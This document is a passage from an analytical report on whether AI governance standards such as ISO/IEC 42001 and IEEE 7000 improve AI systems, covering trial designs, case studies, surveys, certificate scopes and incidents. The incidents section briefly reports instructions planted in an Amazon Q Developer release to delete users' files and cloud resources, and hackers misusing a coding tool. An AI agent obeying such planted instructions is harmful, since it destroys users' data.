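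Some employers will not do what the lottery assigns them. Suppose 60 of the first 100 adopt the standard, and 10 of the second 100 adopt it early at their own expense. The offer has raised adoption by 50 percentage points. If the software wrongly rejects 18% of qualified applicants in the first 100 and 20% in the second 100, the offer has reduced wrongful rejections by 2 points on average. Dividing 2 by 0.5 gives an estimated reduction of 4 points for the employers that adopted because of the offer.

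That calculation assumes that the offer works only through the standard, but free consultants might improve the software even without it. To test this, researchers could give a third group of employers the same number of consulting hours to improve their hiring software, but no standard to follow. If this group did equally well, the standard itself would have added little.

A trial with fewer than 200 employers could easily miss a real effect. Suppose that, after adjusting for the first test, results vary between employers with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 employers in each half, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points. With 25 in each half, the difference would have to be about 4 points for the same chance of detection, or 8 points among the employers that adopted because of the offer.

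Shared suppliers are another complication. If 30 of the employers buy the same scoring tool and one of them persuades the supplier to fix a fault, the other 29 benefit too, including those still waiting for help. To avoid this, the researchers could assign all of a supplier's customers to the same half, but they would then need more employers.

The researchers should also record whether each employer compared groups of applicants, what it found and whether a manager acted on the result. If the first half produced many more impact assessments but its software rejected just as many qualified people, that would be direct evidence of decoupling. If few employers adopted the standard even with free help, the problem would be at step 2.

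This design would not work for the largest AI developers because there are too few of them. A large company could instead randomise its own product teams. For example, it could assign 30 teams to follow IEEE 7000 and 30 to spend the same number of hours on an ordinary risk review, then have outside testers examine the finished products without knowing which method each team had used.

Volunteers for the waiting group may be easy to find if a government offers to pay for small companies' AI audits and receives more applications than it can fund. Choosing companies by lottery would be at least as fair as first come, first served, and the main extra cost would be testing the software of those that weren't chosen.

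## Case studies and surveys of organisations that adopted the standards

Without a trial of that kind, the best evidence on adoption comes from surveys and from organisations that described trying a standard. Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the result. No independent researcher appears to have published observations from inside an organisation while it adopted one of these standards.

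### ATB Financial tests a draft of ISO/IEC 42001

The most detailed case is a Canadian pilot of ISO/IEC 42001. It took place in 2023, according to the RAI Institute, a non-profit that designs certification schemes and took part. The organisation under assessment was ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes a before-and-after test:

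1. ATB filled in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the Canadian government's questionnaire on a system's risks and safeguards.
2. The accounting firm EY turned the draft standard into a list of specific controls and documents, then compared the list with what ATB already did.
3. ATB went through the assessment against the draft and filled in the questionnaire again.

ATB's score for reducing risk went up, though the published report does not include the size of the increase. Some increase was likely even if no software changed, because organisations earn points on the questionnaire for having safeguards, and following the standard involves adopting more of them. ATB also answered the questions itself, and there was no comparison company that answered them twice without using the standard. The Standards Council of Canada claims only a "potential link" between certification and better handling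 of AI risks.

The clearest lasting change was that ATB began requiring AI impact assessments. Staff also realised that an existing feedback channel could collect concerns about AI. Both are changes in procedure. The pilot separately assessed one product, a recommender system for customers, against about 100 questions from the RAI Institute, but the report mentions no change to it.

The hardest task for ATB and EY was finding all the AI that ATB used. In a company of that size, a team outside data science may run its own model, and a supplier may build AI into ordinary business software. If a system is missing from the list, nobody will assess its impact. ATB also found that suppliers might not accept the controls it wanted, and that staff had other priorities. The words "organization" and "bias" caused confusion too. The participants reported this to the international committee, but the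 standard could not be changed.

EY both helped ATB comply and assessed it, which ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid in a real certification. A company without that help might have improved less. But ATB already had an established team for reviewing models and answered to financial regulators, so a less regulated company might have had more to gain.

### An email sorter in Vienna

Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna, was the first organisation to test the IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme on a real system. Its energy company receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day, and sorting them into about 15 categories took one employee the whole working day. The group built software to do the sorting. A person still reads every email and decides how to answer it, so a mistake by the software would probably cause little more than a delay.

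*IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*, published by the IEEE's standards arm, describes the assessment. Five experts rated how likely the software was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged the overall risk low and chose accountability as the most relevant of the scheme's four sets of criteria. Wiener Stadtwerke then wrote a 150-page document addressing 43 criteria, with evidence such as screenshots, organisation charts and meeting minutes. The experts commented on each criterion and suggested improvements.

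The account mentions no change to the software before or after certification and gives no error rate or cost. The software may not have needed changes, but the document is the only definite product of the process. The assessment used only the accountability criteria, so the case provides little evidence of how CertifAIEd handles bias.

The author, Dietmar Schabus, is a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, and the publisher runs the scheme. He acknowledges that the experts found things to improve, but concludes that the framework is excellent and protects the public adequately. A reader who was considering the scheme asked in a comment to see the full report and the lists of values and criteria.

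IEEE SA announced in a press release, *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021), that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark. This could give the impression that experts had examined all of the city's AI, but the certificate covered one email sorter. The same project appears as a use case in the OECD's *Auditing a City of Vienna AI solution with a trustworthy AI framework* (2023) and in slides on the website of Digital Austria (2022), so someone searching for evidence could easily mistake it for several successful cases.

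### Using IEEE 7000 early in a project

A standard is more likely to change a product if the team starts using it before the design is fixed. IEEE 7000 is meant for this stage. One example of its use is Yoma, an online platform for young people in Africa. Slides by Spiekermann and Bednar, published by the Austrian industry association Plattform Industrie 4.0 (2022), set out the platform's design aims. Young people should have as much privacy and control as possible, talented ones should become mentors in their communities, and they should be free to choose whether to respond to African businesses.

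The last aim shows how a value can lead to a feature. To let young people choose whether to respond, the designers might, for example, hide each person's contact details from businesses until that person responds. A team focused only on quick matches might instead let businesses search everyone's profile. However, the slides describe intentions and do not show whether the finished platform gave users this control or whether they benefited.

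There are several other case studies of Value-based Engineering, the method behind IEEE 7000. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) draws on a start-up that offers medical advice by video chat, one of four cases that the method's developers ran themselves. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) also refers to tests in various case studies. Such cases can show that a real company can follow the process, but not that its usual way of working would have led to a worse product, because nobody designed the same product both ways.

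A programme for a June 2024 event in Vienna, posted on Meetup (2024), lists four more Austrian projects. One was for AMS, Austria's public employment service, and Spiekermann was one of its two presenters. Software at an employment service could affect people's chances of finding work, so an independent evaluation of that project would be much more useful than another account of a low-risk system.

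There appear to be no accounts of organisations using the Canadian standard, even from interested parties. In 2020 the CIO Strategy Council and KPMG Canada launched a programme to check organisations' controls against it, according to IT World Canada, but no customer appears to have described the results.

### Certifiers and consultants tell the story

Many accounts of certification to ISO/IEC 42001 come from or describe companies that sell advice on AI. KPMG (2026) says its Canadian firm sought a certificate because organisations that advise clients on responsible AI should be ready to apply the same discipline to themselves. The certifier DQS says its customer Idest similarly wanted a certified system of its own before it advised others. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, presents the software company Siili Solutions as proof that certification has value well beyond compliance.

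These companies may well be sincere, and a consultant who has been through an audit probably gives better advice. But the certificate also helps them win business. Certifiers have little reason to publish a story about a customer who found the process useless.

Certifiers' accounts are more informative about why companies seek certificates and what an audit involves. Sigman (2025), an auditor at the certifier Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that some companies need a certificate because Microsoft requires one from suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, and others want a standard answer to their customers' questionnaires. The first stage of the audit typically takes one or two days and the second takes one to three weeks. Sigman lists better risk management among the benefits but gives no example of a product that changed. A supplier that needs the certificate to keep a big customer may want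 to pass with as little disruption as possible.

BSI, which sells standards and certification, interviewed 16 people at organisations that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early, including compliance officers, security managers and engineers. In *Lessons from businesses adopting the world's first AI Management System standard*, Adams reports five benefits: customer trust, a benchmark for good practice, a way to find gaps, greater efficiency and preparation for regulation.

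Finding gaps is the benefit most likely to affect a system. Interviewees said the standard helped them identify uses of AI they might otherwise have overlooked, and identifying uses was also the main difficulty at ATB. The efficiency gains are less convincing because they come from automating repetitive work with AI, which a company can do without a standard. Most of the organisations thought they would probably seek certification as the standard matured, so much of what they said about certificates was based on expectation rather than experience.

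Adopters rarely publish what they spent. A post on DEV Community, a website for programmers, gives an example for a medium-sized consulting firm:

| | Initial cost | Cost per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and internal work | €65,000 | €20,000 |
| External audits | €15,000 | €10,000 |
| Total | €80,000 | €30,000 |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real company's accounts. If the proportions are roughly right, the auditor receives less than a fifth of the initial cost, and most of the money goes on finding and closing gaps. That would fit ATB's experience, since the biggest challenge within its project was a shortage of resources. The post is not a careful source, though. It also credits ISO/IEC 42001 with a role at Rocket Mortgage, an American lender that saved 40,000 hours of work a year, when the obvious explanation for the saving is the automation.

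### What surveys say about influence

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for AI (HAI), includes a survey on what influences companies' decisions about responsible AI. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not asked | 36% |
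| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not asked | 33% |
| OECD AI principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these | 17% | 12% |

The consultancy McKinsey carried out the survey with the AI Index. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The AI Index labels this round 2025. The survey had no responses from China.

The 36% figure, which would be about 180 of the organisations, is high for a standard that was only two years old, and the share among all businesses that use AI must be lower, perhaps much lower. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in these subjects, so they are more likely than other managers to have heard of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that employ such people are probably also more careful than average.

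"Influence" is also vague. The AI Index does not publish the exact question, and a respondent could reasonably choose ISO/IEC 42001 after getting a certificate, borrowing a few controls or reading a summary. The figure is therefore better evidence that specialists know the standard well than that it has changed their companies' work. The survey first listed the standard in 2025, so there is no trend yet.

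The survey asked about obstacles to responsible AI in general, not to adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Respondents most often cited gaps in knowledge and training (59%, up from 51% a year earlier), followed by limited resources or budgets (48%), uncertainty about regulation (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives. A standard could help with the knowledge gap by giving staff a list of things to do, but adopting one also puts more strain on budgets.

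### Policies, incidents and fairness

The same survey's answers about the effects of responsible-AI policies show why self-reports need checking. The share of organisations without any such policy fell from 24% to 11%, and 25% of respondents said that their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents. Yet only 8% of organisations reported having had an incident, the same share as the year before. Some respondents who claimed a reduction but reported no incident may have had incidents in earlier years, but many were probably relying on an impression rather than a count.

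Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. In a sample of 500, this group would contain only about 40 organisations, so the increase could be due to chance. Better policies can also make incidents look more common, because staff learn to recognise and report them.

The results on fairness are more worrying for loan and job applicants. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The fall is uncertain because the two survey rounds may not have covered the same companies. Still, the figures suggest that organisations can adopt more policies without giving more attention to every kind of harm. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 is largely free to put accuracy first.

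McKinsey also found that organisations with clear responsibility for AI had higher "maturity" scores, averaging 2.6 on a four-level scale against 1.8 for others. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assign responsibility, but this finding may not show that the requirement helps, because the score partly measures governance and naming someone responsible may raise it directly. Larger companies also have more money both to assign responsibility and to improve the other things the score measures.

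### What academic research adds

Academic research has not yet filled the gap. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models and compared the findings with laws and standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. They found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring whether the mechanisms worked. The review covers accountability in general, so it could have missed some studies of ISO/IEC 42001.

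*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) mentions two empirical studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported benefits from ISO/IEC 42001 for resilience, reputation and customer trust. It gives no sample sizes and does not say whether either study included a comparison group, so these results deserve little weight. One study dates from 2024, too soon after the standard's publication to observe lasting effects.

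A researcher with access to a company could learn more by following individual decisions. Suppose a supplier of hiring software is preparing for certification and discovers during its impact assessment that the model marks applicants down for career breaks. The researcher could look for a task assigned to an engineer, a later change to the model, and test results from before and after the change. If the engineers had already fixed the problem before the assessment, the assessment only recorded it. If nobody assigned the task, the requirement produced nothing more than a document. The researcher would need to choose which findings to follow, because the company would naturally suggest the ones that ended well.

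## Certificates, disclosures and the behaviour of deployed systems

Outsiders can count certificates, read what they cover and check what a company publishes about its systems without the company's permission. This evidence is less detailed than a case study, but it can include companies that have no good results to report.

### How many certificates are there?

The best source for certificate counts is ISO's annual survey, which first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. *ISO Survey 2025*, an October 2026 announcement by Global ACI, the international association of accreditors, gives more than 3.28 million valid certificates on 31 December 2025 across all the standards surveyed. About half are for ISO 9001, on quality management. The announcement gives no separate figure for ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard was then two years old, so its share is probably very small.

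When a second year of data arrives, readers should be careful about calling any increase growth. The survey's figures for ISO 9001 show why:

| Year | Valid ISO 9001 certificates |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 883,521 |
| 2023 | 837,978 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 |
| 2025 | 1,611,729 |

ISO's count of ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76% in 2024 and its count for workplace safety by 193%, but most of the increase almost certainly came from better reporting. Harmes-Liedtke (2020) explains in *QI Data* that ISO used to collect the figures by sending certifiers a questionnaire. ISO did not publish a list of those that answered, and some important certifiers in countries such as Japan, the UK and the US did not take part in 2019. The 2024 figures came from the CertSearch database, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*.

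CertSearch has gaps too. An international rule in force since October 2024 requires certifiers to use the database, but Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce it. In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, DAkkS warns certifiers that uploading data voluntarily may breach accreditation law, because the database stores it outside the EU. Some German certificates are included, since the 2024 survey has 45,983 for ISO 9001, but outsiders cannot tell how many are missing.

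Companies can still use the database to check a particular supplier. IAF (2025), then the accreditors' association, announced a service that feeds certificate data directly into a buyer's purchasing software. IAF CertSearch (2025) later added daily charts of certification activity.

The survey counts certificates and the sites they apply to, which makes sense for factories. But even a perfect count would not show how many AI systems the certificates cover, because a certificate for one office could cover a single chatbot or 200 models.

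### Why companies' totals conflict

Press releases give very different impressions of how rare the certificate is. In January 2026 the consulting firm BCG (2026) said it was "among the first 100 organizations worldwide" to receive one, while the IT services company Version 1 (2026) called itself "one of only a handful of businesses globally". Romania Insider's *ASSIST Software Clears One of the World's Newest AI Audits* repeats one practitioner's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of AI companies are certified.

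None of these is a count of certificates. BCG's claim is about how early it was certified, and there could have been many more certificates by the time it announced its own. The number implied by the practitioner's percentage depends on what counts as an AI company. If there are 50,000 of them, fewer than five hold a certificate, which is clearly wrong. If the term includes two million businesses that use AI, the upper limit is 200 certificate holders.

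Totals also depend on whether certificates or companies are counted. KPMG (2025) announced a certificate for its international entity after its firms in Australia, Spain, India and the US had each earned their own. A later certificate in Canada brought the total under the KPMG brand to at least six, which a journalist might count as one company.

Accreditation also causes confusion, because a certifier can issue certificates before it is accredited. A company may count such a certificate in its publicity, although the ISO Survey would not include it. BSI (2024) announced that the Dutch accreditor had recognised it as a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 on 9 December 2024, almost a year after the standard came out.

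This may be why several organisations appear to have been first. Explore Agentic, an anonymous reference site, names KPMG Australia, which BSI audited. *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, from the site AI Governance Handbook, names Anthropic, which was certified in January 2025. But Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had already announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, and claimed only to be the first major cloud provider with one.

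Some announcements do not claim certification. Oracle says it is among the first cloud providers to "pursue" the standard, which a company can do for years without an audit. A buyer who needs proof should ask for the certificate and its number.

### What the large developers' certificates cover

Several large AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic and IBM, hold certificates. Google and Microsoft have announced certificates for particular products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

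AWS's original certificate covered four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers;
- Amazon Q Business, an assistant for companies' staff;
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents;
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

The list covers a small part of Amazon's AI. It leaves out Rekognition (the AWS service that analyses faces and other images), the Alexa voice assistant and the software that recommends products to shoppers. Amazon's certificate therefore gives no assurance to someone whose face Rekognition fails to match.

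In November 2025 AWS passed its first yearly surveillance audit with no findings. The auditors did not have to measure how many mistakes Amazon Transcribe makes or whether it transcribes all accents equally accurately.

IBM's certificate covers only its Granite family of models, according to Explore Agentic. It does not cover IBM's other AI products or systems that customers build with Granite. If a bank uses a Granite model to sort loan applications, for example, the certificate does not cover the bank's tests or decisions.

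KPMG's case differs because the boundary runs between legal entities. A client of a national KPMG firm that has no certificate of its own could easily read KPMG International's announcement and assume it applied to the advice they were buying.

Narrow scopes are often sensible. A company can learn to run the management system on a few products before adding others, and a customer who buys only Transcribe may not care whether the certificate covers Alexa. But publicity that leaves out the scope can mislead. The company Version 1 refers to "our certified AI solutions", although its certificate applies only to its management system.

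### Are certified developers more open?

Certification would be more useful to the public if certified companies also disclosed more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data sources, energy use and policies for users. A company gets a point for each item it discloses adequately.

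| Company | Score out of 100 | Certificate described above |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Granite models |
| Writer | 72 | |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes |
| Google | 41 | Some products |
| Amazon | 39 | Four AWS services |
| OpenAI | 35 | |
| DeepSeek | 32 | |
| Meta | 31 | |
| Alibaba | 26 | |
| Mistral | 18 | |
| Midjourney | 14 | |
| xAI | 14 | |

The three certified companies, IBM, Anthropic and Amazon, average 60, and the other ten average 35. Most of the gap is due to IBM. Without it, Anthropic and Amazon average 42.5. With IBM included, moving Google into the certified group makes the averages 55 and 34.

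Chance could also produce a gap of this size. Of the 286 possible groups of three companies out of the 13, 21 (about 7%) have an average of at least 60. The blank cells are also uncertain because there is no complete public list of certificates. If Writer turned out to hold a certificate, the gap would grow.

The bigger problem is that the companies differ in other ways. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose considerably more than those that sell to consumers. Business customers send suppliers long questionnaires about risk. A supplier may respond by publishing more and getting a certificate, without either causing the other.

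A company's score on the index also depends on its effort. Companies that chose to write their own transparency report and discuss it with the researchers scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. A company willing to fill in a long report for academics is probably also more willing than most to prepare for an audit.

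Changes in scores between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index seem to favour the certificate even more, although the researchers rewrote many of the indicators between the two. Amazon and Anthropic, which were certified in that period, fell by only 2 and 5 points, while OpenAI fell by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. But Google fell by just 6, and Amazon had less room to fall, since it started from 41 points and Meta from 60.

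No company in the index, certified or not, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions can score higher than its abilities warrant. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to publish the extent of this overlap, and certification has evidently not led them to do so.

The index measures what companies tell the public about their models. A developer could score 95 and still sell a model that treats some job applicants unfairly, though outsiders would have a better chance of finding out.

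### Incidents at certified organisations

Researchers could use incident databases to look for signs that certified companies' systems cause less harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the companies involved but not whether they held a certificate. A researcher has to match incidents to certificates by hand, then check whether each certificate covered the system involved and was in force at the time. Three well-known cases show how difficult this is.

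The first is a lawsuit against Workday, an American company whose software helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections, alleging that the software discriminated against him. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants too, without deciding whether the software was biased. Workday denies the allegations. It announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025, after Mobley's rejections, so the case is not evidence that certification failed to protect applicants.

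In the second case, in July 2025, an attacker inserted instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon said no customer resources were affected. AWS was certified, but Q Developer, unlike the similarly named Q Business, was not one of the four services in its certification announcement.

In the third case the company, Anthropic, was already certified. It disclosed in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The public knows about this because Anthropic investigated and published what it found. A company that did not look for misuse would have had nothing to disclose and would appear safer in a database.

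These cases are not enough to calculate an incident rate. Suppose 5 of 100 certified companies and 50 of 10,000 others appear in a database. The certified companies look ten times as likely to have an incident, but they may also have a thousand times as many users and more journalists watching them. The comparison would require incidents per million uses, which companies rarely publish.

It would also need agreement on what to count. Muhammad and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 has no technical classification of AI failures and no method for scoring a system's exposure to risk. One certified lender might log every wrongful refusal as an incident, while another logs only system crashes.

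Records kept for certification may help an investigator after an incident, although the incident does not prove that the company broke the standard. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss a hypothetical medical company that uses an AI agent, and note that to be certified, the company must at least have documented that the agent takes actions.

### Before and after certification

None of the certifiers' and customers' accounts described earlier gives a system's error rate both before and after the company adopted a standard, although a company can easily measure this using only its own test data. The ATB Financial pilot came closest, but it compared two scores on a questionnaire about safeguards.

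Certifiers have not advertised a fall in errors, though they would have good reason to if they had measured one. This does not show that errors stayed the same, because the audit does not require measuring them and few companies want to publish their software's past error rates.

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed academic research and found a similar gap. They also explain why the existing measurements are hard to combine. Technical researchers measure bias and false statements, for example, but governance researchers don't measure how well human oversight works or whether people get wrong decisions corrected. A study of certification would need both kinds of measurement for the same system.

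### Canada's published impact assessments

Governments can require the disclosures that voluntary standards leave to companies, as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does with federal departments' Algorithmic Impact Assessments.

For years, nobody outside Canada's federal government could tell how many of its AI systems should have had an impact assessment. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries from 42 institutions. Departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments by then, roughly one for every ten systems in the register.

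Many of the systems in the register need no assessment because they do things like translating documents or analysing satellite images, and do not help to decide anyone's case. Others are still in development or are older than the Directive, so departments did not necessarily ignore the rule nine times out of ten. Conversely, the Directive covers simple rule-based software that may not count as AI and so may not be in the register.

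To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher would have to identify the systems in the register that affect decisions about people and look for an assessment of each. If 50 of the 400 systems affected such decisions and 40 of those had assessments, compliance would be good, at 80%. If 200 affected them and only 40 had assessments, it would be poor, at 20%. The register makes it much easier for a journalist or an opposition politician to ask about a particular system than when the only public list was of departments that had complied.

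Nobody can do the same for CAN/DGSI 101 or ISO/IEC 42001, because there is no list of the systems their users should have assessed.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, a private employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share.

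In the earlier example, the delivery company's model shortlisted 21% of men and 18.5% of women. Under the New York law, the company would have to publish the ratio of the women's rate to the men's, which is 0.88. The law sets no minimum, so a ratio of 0.5 would not break it, though it might lead to a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the law specifies the measure and requires the result to be made public.

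Lucas Wright, a researcher at Cornell University, and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit has several possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, or it may be breaking the law. It may also have decided that the law does not apply to its tool, since the city's rules cover only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement. The share of covered employers that posted an audit would be 9% if 200 of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, but 90% if only 20 did.

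Employers also had a reason to choose the second explanation. Posting an audit can give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while the city's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to let recruiters make the final choice, argue that the tool is not covered, and publish no audit.

The city did little to test such arguments. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one that failed to comply. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

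The 18 reports published under New York's law gave the public measured results for particular hiring tools. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate never has to do that, so the New York case does not show that binding rules work no better than voluntary ones. The law was weak because each employer could decide privately whether it was covered, and almost nobody checked. A company has the same freedom when it sets the scope of its own certificate, and it does not risk even a small fine if it chooses badly.

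A better rule would require every large employer to post a statement on whether it uses software to screen applicants, and why any such tool falls outside the law. An employer with nothing to disclose would need only one sentence. Inspectors could sample the statements, and a missing one would be a clear violation. Canada's register similarly lists systems whether or not they need an impact assessment.

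Publishing the results also has an effect only if someone reads them. A job seeker is unlikely to study a table of selection rates before applying, but a competitor, a journalist or a trade union might.

### What a real test would need

Researchers could learn much more from outside if certifiers and companies published a few facts about each certificate:

- The exact scope, including the names of the AI systems it covers. Certifiers could add this to CertSearch.
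- The date when the organisation began preparing, as well as the date of the certificate. Most changes to a system probably happen before the final audit, so a comparison that starts on the certificate's date would miss them.
- Certificates that expired or that certifiers suspended or withdrew. Otherwise the companies that gave up disappear from the data, and the remaining ones look better.
- The reason for seeking the certificate. A company that volunteers may differ from one whose largest customer insisted.

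They would also need repeated measurements of the same systems, starting before the preparation. Outside testers could, for example, send the same kinds of fictional applications through 40 hiring tools every three months and record how often each tool rejects a qualified applicant. Each result should include the tool's version. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that suppliers and users change models and prompts after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

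The testers would also have to measure similar tools from uncertified companies. Suppose wrongful rejections fall from 20% to 15% at the companies that get certified, and from 21% to 18% at the others. The certified companies improved by 5 points, but 3 of those points may reflect better models that everyone could buy. The estimated effect of certification is the remaining 2 points, assuming both groups would have improved equally without certification.

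That last condition is hard to check. Several measurements from before companies began preparing for certification would help, because they would show whether the companies that later sought certificates were already improving faster. Testers could do much of this work without the companies' cooperation, since anyone can buy many of the hiring tools, but it is too late to measure the period before certification at AWS, Anthropic and IBM.

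## What studies of older quality, environmental and security standards found

Nobody has measured AI systems before and after certification, but researchers have made similar measurements for older standards. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause structure with ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Companies have held certificates to the first two since before 2000, so researchers have had time to compare them with companies that never applied.

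### Why certified companies can look better than they are

Suppose 100 factories get an ISO 14001 certificate and another 100 do not. The table shows invented figures for the average number of chemical spills per factory in the year before the first group began preparing for certification and in the year after it was certified.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 6 | 4 | −2 |
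| Uncertified factories | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Factories that became certified already had four fewer spills a year than other factories (6 against 10), because tidier factories were more likely to apply. This selection effect accounts for four of the five fewer spills a year that a certifier could truthfully advertise after certification (4 against 9).

Looking only at the certified factories avoids that mistake. Their annual spills fell by two, but spills at the uncertified factories also fell by one. Subtracting the second fall from the first, as in the earlier example of hiring tools, gives an estimate that the standard prevented one spill a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

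The comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, which could be wrong for several reasons. Some factories may have applied after an unusually bad year, when the number of spills would probably have fallen anyway. A new director may have replaced the old pipes and applied for a certificate in the same month, in which case the new pipes would explain the improvement.

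The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of spills or the same percentage. Spills at the uncertified factories fell by a tenth. If spills at the certified factories would also have fallen by a tenth without certification, they would have gone from 6 to 5.4, and the estimated effect is 1.4 spills rather than 1.

Selection can also make a standard look less effective than it is. If factories in trouble with the regulator are the most likely to seek certification, they may improve a lot and still look no better than other factories.

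### ISO 14001 and clean air rules

Something similar may have happened in the United States. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 facilities legally classed as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. For each facility, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking clean air rules.

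Before any adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5%. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year.

The adjustment had two steps. The first modelled which facilities joined. Those with a middling compliance record in 1995 and 1996 were more likely to join than those that had always or never complied, and frequent inspections also made joining more likely. The second step compared compliance while holding constant each facility's earlier record, size, industry, inspections and state policies. It also corrected for traits missing from the data. This correction implied that the facilities that joined had unmeasured traits that would have led to more violations without the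 certificate. On these figures, they would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without it.

The adjusted effect is seven times the raw gap, so its size depends heavily on the model, although simpler models also linked certification to better compliance. One assumption is that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that American clean air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting, not quantities of pollution. But a dirtier facility may also have a more complicated permit, with more conditions to break. They report that the result holds without this assumption, but the model then relies on the hidden traits following a particular statistical distribution.

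Another possible explanation is that regulators treat certified facilities more leniently. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw an ISO 14001 certificate as a sign of some commitment to the environment. One said that very few colleagues would pass certified facilities without proper scrutiny. But regulators decide who is out of compliance, so even slightly more lenient treatment could account for some of the 25 days.

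An organization can comply with the law without polluting less. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski reported that ISO 14001 members do both on average.

Studies that Potoski and Prakash reviewed in 2005 found mixed results for other voluntary environmental programmes. After companies joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, their releases of the chemicals it covered fell significantly. Electric utilities that promised to limit their carbon dioxide emissions cut them no more than other utilities did. Responsible Care, a chemical industry scheme that required a management system much as ISO 14001 does, did not seem to reduce its members' pollution.

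The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that a management system is not enough by itself. Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001's outside audits deter certified companies from shirking, but they could not test this with their data.

### ISO 9001 and the survival of companies

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

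Matching adjusts for differences that researchers can see in the data, such as size and industry, but not for what managers know about their own prospects. A company that expects to close next year will not spend months preparing for an audit, so some of the difference in survival probably existed before any company began to adopt the standard.

These outcomes are also weak evidence of product quality. Many large customers buy only from suppliers with an ISO 9001 certificate, so a certificate could bring in orders and help a company survive even if its products had no fewer defects. The same could happen with AI suppliers whose customers insist on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so their sales would be a poor guide to whether their software had improved.

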